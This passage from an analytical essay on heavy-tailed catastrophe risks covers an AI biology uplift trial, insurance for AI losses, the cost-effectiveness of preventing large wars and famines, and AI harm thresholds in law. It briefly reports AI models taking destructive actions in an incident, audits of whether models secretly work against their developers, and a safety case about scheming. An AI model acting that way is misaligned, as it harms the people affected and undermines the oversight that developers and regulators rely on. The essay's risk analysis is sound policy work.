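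The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in research. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI having anything from a substantial negative to a substantial positive effect on the chance of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get through more of the steps before they failed.

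AI helped far more with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues found that their participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences and materials from the models, and that both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Skill on a written test may therefore be a poor measure of what someone can do in a laboratory.

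Suppose the pooled result applied directly to the number of successful attacks. The invented misuse event in the previous section had a 1% chance, a median of 100,000 deaths and σ = 2.5.

| Change | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 23,000 |
| Attacks 0.74 times as frequent | 17,000 |
| Attacks 1.42 times as frequent | 32,000 |
| Attacks 2.62 times as frequent | 60,000 |
| Frequency unchanged, σ = 3 | 90,000 |

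Moderately increasing the spread of death tolls raises expected deaths more than using the upper end of the trial's interval does. The trial provides no evidence about that spread, because Hong and colleagues measured whether beginners finished a harmless version of the work. How many people an attack would kill depends on which disease the attackers chose, how it spread and how governments responded.

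The trial was not meant to study the tail, and its participants were also the wrong people for that. The deadliest attacks would more likely come from skilled groups, and AI might help those groups in ways that a beginner could not use. In an earlier RAND exercise, researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, and access to AI made little difference to whether their plans were viable. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have settled on a deadlier weapon.

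### Past losses from a changing technology

The trial used models from mid-2025, which are already old. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete without human help doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. A five-year loss record would mostly describe systems that few people still use.

An analyst who knew that losses were growing at a steady rate could correct a historical average for that growth. For example, if the average loss per incident doubled every year and each year had the same number of incidents, the five-year average would be 39% of the latest year's average and 19% of the next year's.

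A change in the tail is much harder to detect. For the fitting method used on wars, the standard error of the exponent is about α/√n, so distinguishing an exponent of 1.4 from one of 1.2 at two standard errors takes nearly 200 events above the minimum loss. The difference matters because a drop from 1.4 to 1.2 raises the share of expected harm from the worst tenth of events from 52% to 68%. AI systems might also change so much while insurers record 200 serious losses that the earliest and latest losses come from systems with little in common.

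New AI abilities can also cause kinds of loss that no earlier record contains. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Earlier claims came from systems without this ability. The simplest compound Poisson model assumes a constant rate of events and an unchanging loss distribution, and both assumptions fail in a case like this.

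Past losses can also overstate future ones when conditions change. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off and expect later incidents to be less severe because the company has improved its controls. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions like those of Mythos 5. Other executives and researchers told Mills they had limited confidence that the companies could prevent all such behaviour, because the models find routes that nobody anticipated.

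Trout and colleagues credit nuclear insurers with setting remarkably accurate prices by the 1970s, despite having very few accidents to learn from. They also estimate that the cycle of developing a technology, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear power plants and eight months for AI agents. They see the shorter cycle as a chance to learn faster, but it also means that each lesson goes out of date sooner, which makes the nuclear precedent less reassuring for AI.

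They propose testing current systems repeatedly instead of relying on old claims, much as companies hire people to attack their own networks. Researchers can rerun these tests on each new AI system to measure how often safeguards fail. Estimating deaths from a failure rate would still require a model of what happens after a safeguard fails, like the harm function for nuclear winter.

OpenAI gave four outside organisations access in November 2026, which should produce more evidence on safeguards. ITPro reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing controls would detect this. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold some material for security or commercial reasons.

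## What a dominant tail implies for spending and policy

If the worst events account for most expected deaths, it may seem that most of the money for preventing deaths should go to preventing those events. Hanson makes this argument for hazards with tail exponents below 1, such as wars and plagues. He argues that anyone willing to pay to prevent small events of these kinds should be willing to pay far more to prevent the ones that would harm a large fraction of humanity.

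He adds that large wars and plagues often begin as small ones that go wrong, so preventing the small ones may be the best way to prevent the large ones. In other cases the two aims conflict. Staying put until told to move is good advice in a small fire in a large building, but it was bad advice in the World Trade Center. Nuclear weapons may also discourage small wars but encourage large ones.

In *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, Grilo objects that arguments for prioritising the deadliest catastrophes can neglect probability. He quotes Christian Ruhl of the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, who wrote that preventing a full nuclear war that kills 1 billion people would be 10,000 times more effective, all else equal, than preventing an act of nuclear terrorism that kills 100,000. This is true if the two events are equally likely, but the advantage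 disappears if the war is 10,000 times less likely.

### When large events are the better target

The deaths that a programme prevents per dollar depend on three things:

deaths prevented per dollar = chance of the event × lives saved if it happens ÷ cost

Suppose each of these changes with severity s as a power law. The chance of an event in a given factor of ten, such as 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, is proportional to s^(−α). If the lives saved are proportional to s^β and the cost to s^γ, then

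deaths prevented per dollar ∝ s^(β − α − γ)

Large events are the better target if β is greater than α + γ. A programme that prevents a fixed share of events has β = 1, because each prevented event saves everyone it would have killed. A stockpile that can feed 10,000 people has β = 0, because it saves the same number however many are starving.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a war that kills about 10,000 people. One programme targets these wars and another targets wars that kill about 10 million. Each programme costs $100 million a year and prevents 1% of the wars it targets.

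| Target | Chance per year | Deaths prevented per year | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small wars | 10% | 10 | $10 million |
| Large wars, α = 0.53 | 0.26% | 257 | $390,000 |
| Large wars, α = 1 | 0.01% | 10 | $10 million |
| Large wars, α = 1.4 | 0.0006% | 0.6 | $160 million |

With Clauset's exponent for wars between states, 0.53, the programme for large wars is 26 times as cost-effective as the other. It would lose that advantage if it cost more than 26 times as much, which is possible because relations between great powers may be harder to change than a border dispute.

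The dividing line between targeting larger and smaller events is α = 1, but a power law is tail-dominated whenever α is below about 1.43. At α = 1.2, the worst tenth of events account for 68% of expected deaths, yet each tenfold range of severity contributes only 63% as many expected deaths as the range below it. A programme that prevents a fixed share of events, at the same cost for every size, would therefore save more lives by targeting smaller events, even though the estimate is tail-dominated.

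Grilo used an exponent of 1.6 for war deaths and concluded that spending on wars 1,000 times as deadly should be only 0.00158% as large. But he compared wars at exact death tolls, such as 100 and 100,000, rather than ranges that widen with severity. That method favours spending on smaller wars for any positive exponent, so it cannot test Hanson's claim. Comparing ranges that each span a factor of ten raises the figure to 1.6%. Grilo has since accepted that ranges may better describe what programmes do.

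Grilo's exponent is also probably too high by one. It is the average of a published range from 1.35 to 1.74, which looks like it describes the probability density, since the tail exponents reported for wars run from about 0.4 to 0.8. If the tail exponent is 0.6, wars 1,000 times as deadly contribute 16 times as many expected deaths. His principle is right, but terrorism, with a tail exponent of about 1.4, is a better example of it than war.

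### Preventing a war, containing it or feeding the survivors

A catastrophe must start, grow and then kill people, and spending can reduce the chance of each stage. Grilo discusses a scheme in which Owen Cotton-Barratt calls the defences against these stages prevention, response and resilience. The chance of extinction is the product of the three stages' probabilities, so halving any one of those probabilities halves the chance of extinction.

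However, the number of lives saved depends on which stage is halved. Grilo's figures give a 3.3% chance of a large nuclear war before 2050, with about 337 million direct deaths and 392 million famine deaths.

| Measure | Expected deaths prevented in large wars before 2050 |
|---|---|
| Halve the chance of any nuclear attack | 12 million |
| Halve the chance that an attack escalates | 12 million |
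| Halve the famine death rate | 6.5 million |

Preventing attacks also prevents the deaths in smaller nuclear wars. Food preparations would not save people killed by the explosions, but they could also help after a volcanic eruption. Grilo expects prevention to deserve more money than response, and response more than resilience, because the earlier defences are used more often. That is plausible if the costs are similar, but a government may find it much cheaper to plan food production than to change how a rival would behave in a crisis.

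Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that each such measure reduces the value of the others. If a government had already halved the chance of a large war, halving the famine death rate would prevent 3.2 million expected deaths instead of 6.5 million. This is a reason to spread money across the stages unless one is much cheaper to improve.

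### What resilient foods might cost per life saved

Resilient foods, such as seaweed and sugar made from wood, could replace part of a lost harvest. Grilo combined his famine estimate with figures from Denkenberger and Pearce's 2016 study and found that planning and research for such foods would save a life for $28.70. That would make this work about 100 times as cost-effective as the top charities of GiveWell, which ranks charities by the good they do per dollar.

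He doesn't believe this result. He suspects the 2016 inputs are very optimistic and guesses that the true cost-effectiveness is within a factor of ten or so of GiveWell's top charities, though he warns that this correction could easily change. His scepticism deserves some weight because he was a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes these foods.

The dispute about soot matters nearly as much. If the foods prevented a fixed share of famine deaths, the cost per life saved would be about $240 with the Los Alamos soot figure and $3.50 with Toon's. Even $240 would be very cheap, so the most important question is whether a research programme would lead people to produce the food after a war. Its trials and factory plans could be useless in a country without electricity, banks or fuel.

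*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods with that of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It measures the long-term benefit of avoiding outcomes such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. One version of the model, based partly on a survey of researchers, gave about 84% to 98% confidence that the foods are more cost-effective. The comparison extends to the 100 millionth dollar spent on them.

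When benefits have a heavy tail, confidence that one programme is better than another is a poor guide to which one to fund. Suppose a food programme is certain to produce 10 units of benefit, while an AI programme at the same price has an 84% chance of producing nothing and a 16% chance of producing 100 units. The food programme is better with 84% confidence, but the AI programme has the higher average benefit, at 16 units. The choice depends on average benefit, which can't be calculated from the confidence level alone.

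*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, by the same researchers, reports 50% to 88% confidence that spending about $40 million on preparing for such a loss would be more cost-effective than spending on AGI safety. The researchers still thought that AGI safety was more important and should receive more money in total. Both conclusions can hold because a neglected problem may offer a few very cheap opportunities. Grilo doubts that resilient foods can compete with the best work on AI or pandemics as a way to improve the long-term future.

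### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments decide how much to spend on road safety and clean air by putting a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates to derive a chance of about 1.85% per decade that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI will cause one.

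They propose a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five in nine people, so the reduction would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. The value of a statistical life turns this into money:

0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

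181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The last line discounts the benefit by 7% a year, as if it all arrived at the end of the decade. The assumptions about money are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. These figures count only American lives.

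The estimated reduction in risk is the least well-supported number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the possible worlds that fit present evidence, but this restates their judgement without testing it. The programme breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 3% of their baseline. If the baseline were ten times lower, the measures would have to remove about a third of it to break even.

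The case for most of the programme does not depend on such speculative numbers, though. Its itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for biological threats. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures would cost per year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so this reduction would cut the risk by a fifth.

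The nuclear and AI measures, which would cost up to $10 billion each, do depend on the tail. At the same cautious prices, they would pay for themselves if together they prevented a global catastrophe in only about one in 32,000 cases. That requirement is much easier to meet than one in 1,000, but we can't tell from any record whether the measures meet it.

### How valuing future generations changes the priorities

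If the loss of all later generations counts alongside present deaths, extinction or a permanent collapse can be far worse than a catastrophe that kills 99% of people. Spending then shifts from hazards that could kill billions to those that could make recovery impossible.

Nuclear war shows the size of this change. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century, but only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential. His estimate for AI is 10%, counting only permanent destruction. On these estimates, if such destruction by AI would kill 5 billion people, AI is at least twice as likely as nuclear war to kill that many, but it is 100 times as likely to permanently destroy humanity's potential.

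Discounting can remove most of this effect. At 3% a year, a benefit 500 years from now is worth less than one two-millionth as much as the same benefit today. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a zero discount rate in its main model, on the ethical ground that all generations count equally. It finds substantial benefits from halving all non-natural risks for a century, but their value falls as the discount rate rises.

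Refuges are the clearest case of spending that only the benefit to future generations can justify. Hanson suggests hidden rooms deep in a mine, stocked with supplies and perhaps occupied by people who already know how to hunt, gather and farm. A refuge that saved 100 people in an event with a one in 500,000 chance per year would prevent 0.0002 expected deaths a year. For someone who gives great weight to future generations, such a refuge might still be among the best available investments.

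Refuges are useful only if some disasters would leave humanity close to the minimum number of survivors needed for recovery. Under Hanson's soft cutoff, where people differ in their ability to survive, halving that minimum reduces the extinction risk by about 25%. He says reducing the minimum from 1,000 to 10 would be like making disasters 50 times rarer, but his formula gives a factor of only about 6.6 (100^0.41). Under the hard cutoff, a disaster almost never leaves humanity near that minimum, so he sees little point in preparing for that case.

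Grilo's essay reaches a different conclusion about the long-term future, finding that saving a life has less expected value in more severe catastrophes. He assumes that the long-term benefit of saving a life is inversely proportional to the number of people left, so a life is worth 1,000 times as much if the population has fallen by 99.9%. Forecasters with good records gave a 9.05% chance that a catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction. From these forecasts he derives a tail exponent of 0.153 for the ratio of the initial to the final population. The expected value of saving a life, which also accounts for the probability of each ratio, is then only 35% as high when the ratio is 1,000 times larger.

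This calculation has the same problem as the one for wars. If each range of population ratios spans a factor of ten, the expected value in the range 1,000 times further out is about 350 times as high. The expected value would fall with severity only if the chance of extinction by 2100 were below about one in 20 million, but Grilo's own guess is 0.1%, mostly from AI. His conclusion may still hold for nuclear war alone, where he puts the annual chance of extinction at about 6 in a trillion.

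A reader of the essay also objected that a new technology could cause very large catastrophes without causing small ones. Grilo answered that the far tail of past war deaths is thin, but that is weak evidence about a technology with no record.

Shulman and Thornley oppose basing government policy on the full value of future generations, because it could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices. They expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to achieve almost as much, since it would justify funding the most effective measures. The analysis can also count citizens' wish to protect later generations as a benefit. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for that protection, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

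### Why insurers need capital for the tail

An insurer with a dominant tail needs far more capital than it takes to cover its expected losses. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. Expected claims are $10 million a year whether the losses are independent or all come from one shared fault, but in a bad year the shared fault produces $1 billion in claims, far more than independent losses are likely to reach.

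| Pattern of claims | Expected claims | Claims exceeded in fewer than 1 in 200 years | Capital needed beyond expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $10 million | $19 million | $9 million |
| 1% chance that everyone claims | $10 million | $1 billion | $990 million |

If investors require 8 percentage points a year more than safe assets pay, because they may lose their capital, premiums must total about $10.7 million in the independent case and $89 million in the shared-fault case. Customers with a shared fault therefore pay nearly nine times their expected losses, or the insurer excludes that fault from the policy.

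The one-in-200-year standard used in European regulation ignores how bad rarer years are. Suppose the shared fault has a 0.4% chance of occurring and causes claims of $2.5 million per customer. Expected claims are still $10 million, but the one-in-200-year loss is zero. An insurer that held only the capital implied by that percentile would fail if the fault it insures against occurred.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude AI losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from a failure at a company that supplies models to many customers. For the largest AI risks, they propose a mutual insurer owned by developers, government guarantees, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. They warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers suddenly withdrew. After the attacks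 of 11 September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

These arrangements can pay for economic losses, but no fund can compensate for the deaths of billions of people. For the far tail, insurance can help only if its prices or conditions make the event less likely.

### Harm thresholds in law and company policy

Rules for advanced AI often define the harm they are meant to prevent by a minimum number of casualties or a minimum financial loss. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both do this and count only harm that arises in certain ways, such as through help with biological weapons.

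| Rule or document | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53, signed in September 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

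Some companies set no numerical threshold for severe harm. Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, but did not define "severe harm". In related work, it had said that society should decide what counts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues in response that nobody can assess such an argument without knowing the scale of harm it covers. It instead defines severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

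They then gave two examples of severe harm without skilled deception. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, meets their definition. The other, a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below their threshold.

Under a single threshold, 100 deaths and 100 million deaths count the same. This matters little if crossing the threshold only triggers a duty to report an incident or publish a safety plan, but it matters much more if a company or regulator measures safety by the chance of crossing it.

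Suppose an AI system has a 0.9% chance of causing 100 deaths and a 0.1% chance of causing 100 million. The developer can afford one of two safeguards, each of which halves one of these chances.

| Safeguard | Chance of at least 100 deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100,001 |
| Halves the chance of 100 deaths | 0.55% | 100,000 |
| Halves the chance of 100 million deaths | 0.95% | 50,001 |

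A developer who tried to minimise the chance of crossing the threshold would choose the safeguard that prevents less than one expected death over the one that prevents 50,000.

Regulators could avoid this by setting several thresholds, with a lower permitted probability for each higher death toll. These limits would form a downward slope on an FN curve, which plots the chance of exceeding each number of deaths. If the permitted chance of at least 100 deaths were one in 1,000 a year and fell tenfold with each tenfold rise in deaths, the limit for 100 million deaths would be one in a billion. That slope corresponds to a tail exponent of 1, so the tail would still dominate expected deaths for a system exactly at the limit. Preventing this would require an exponent above about 1.43, which would lower the limit for 100 million deaths to less than one in 380 billion. No test could confirm a probability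 that small, so a regulator would have to judge the developer's explanation of why such an event could not happen.
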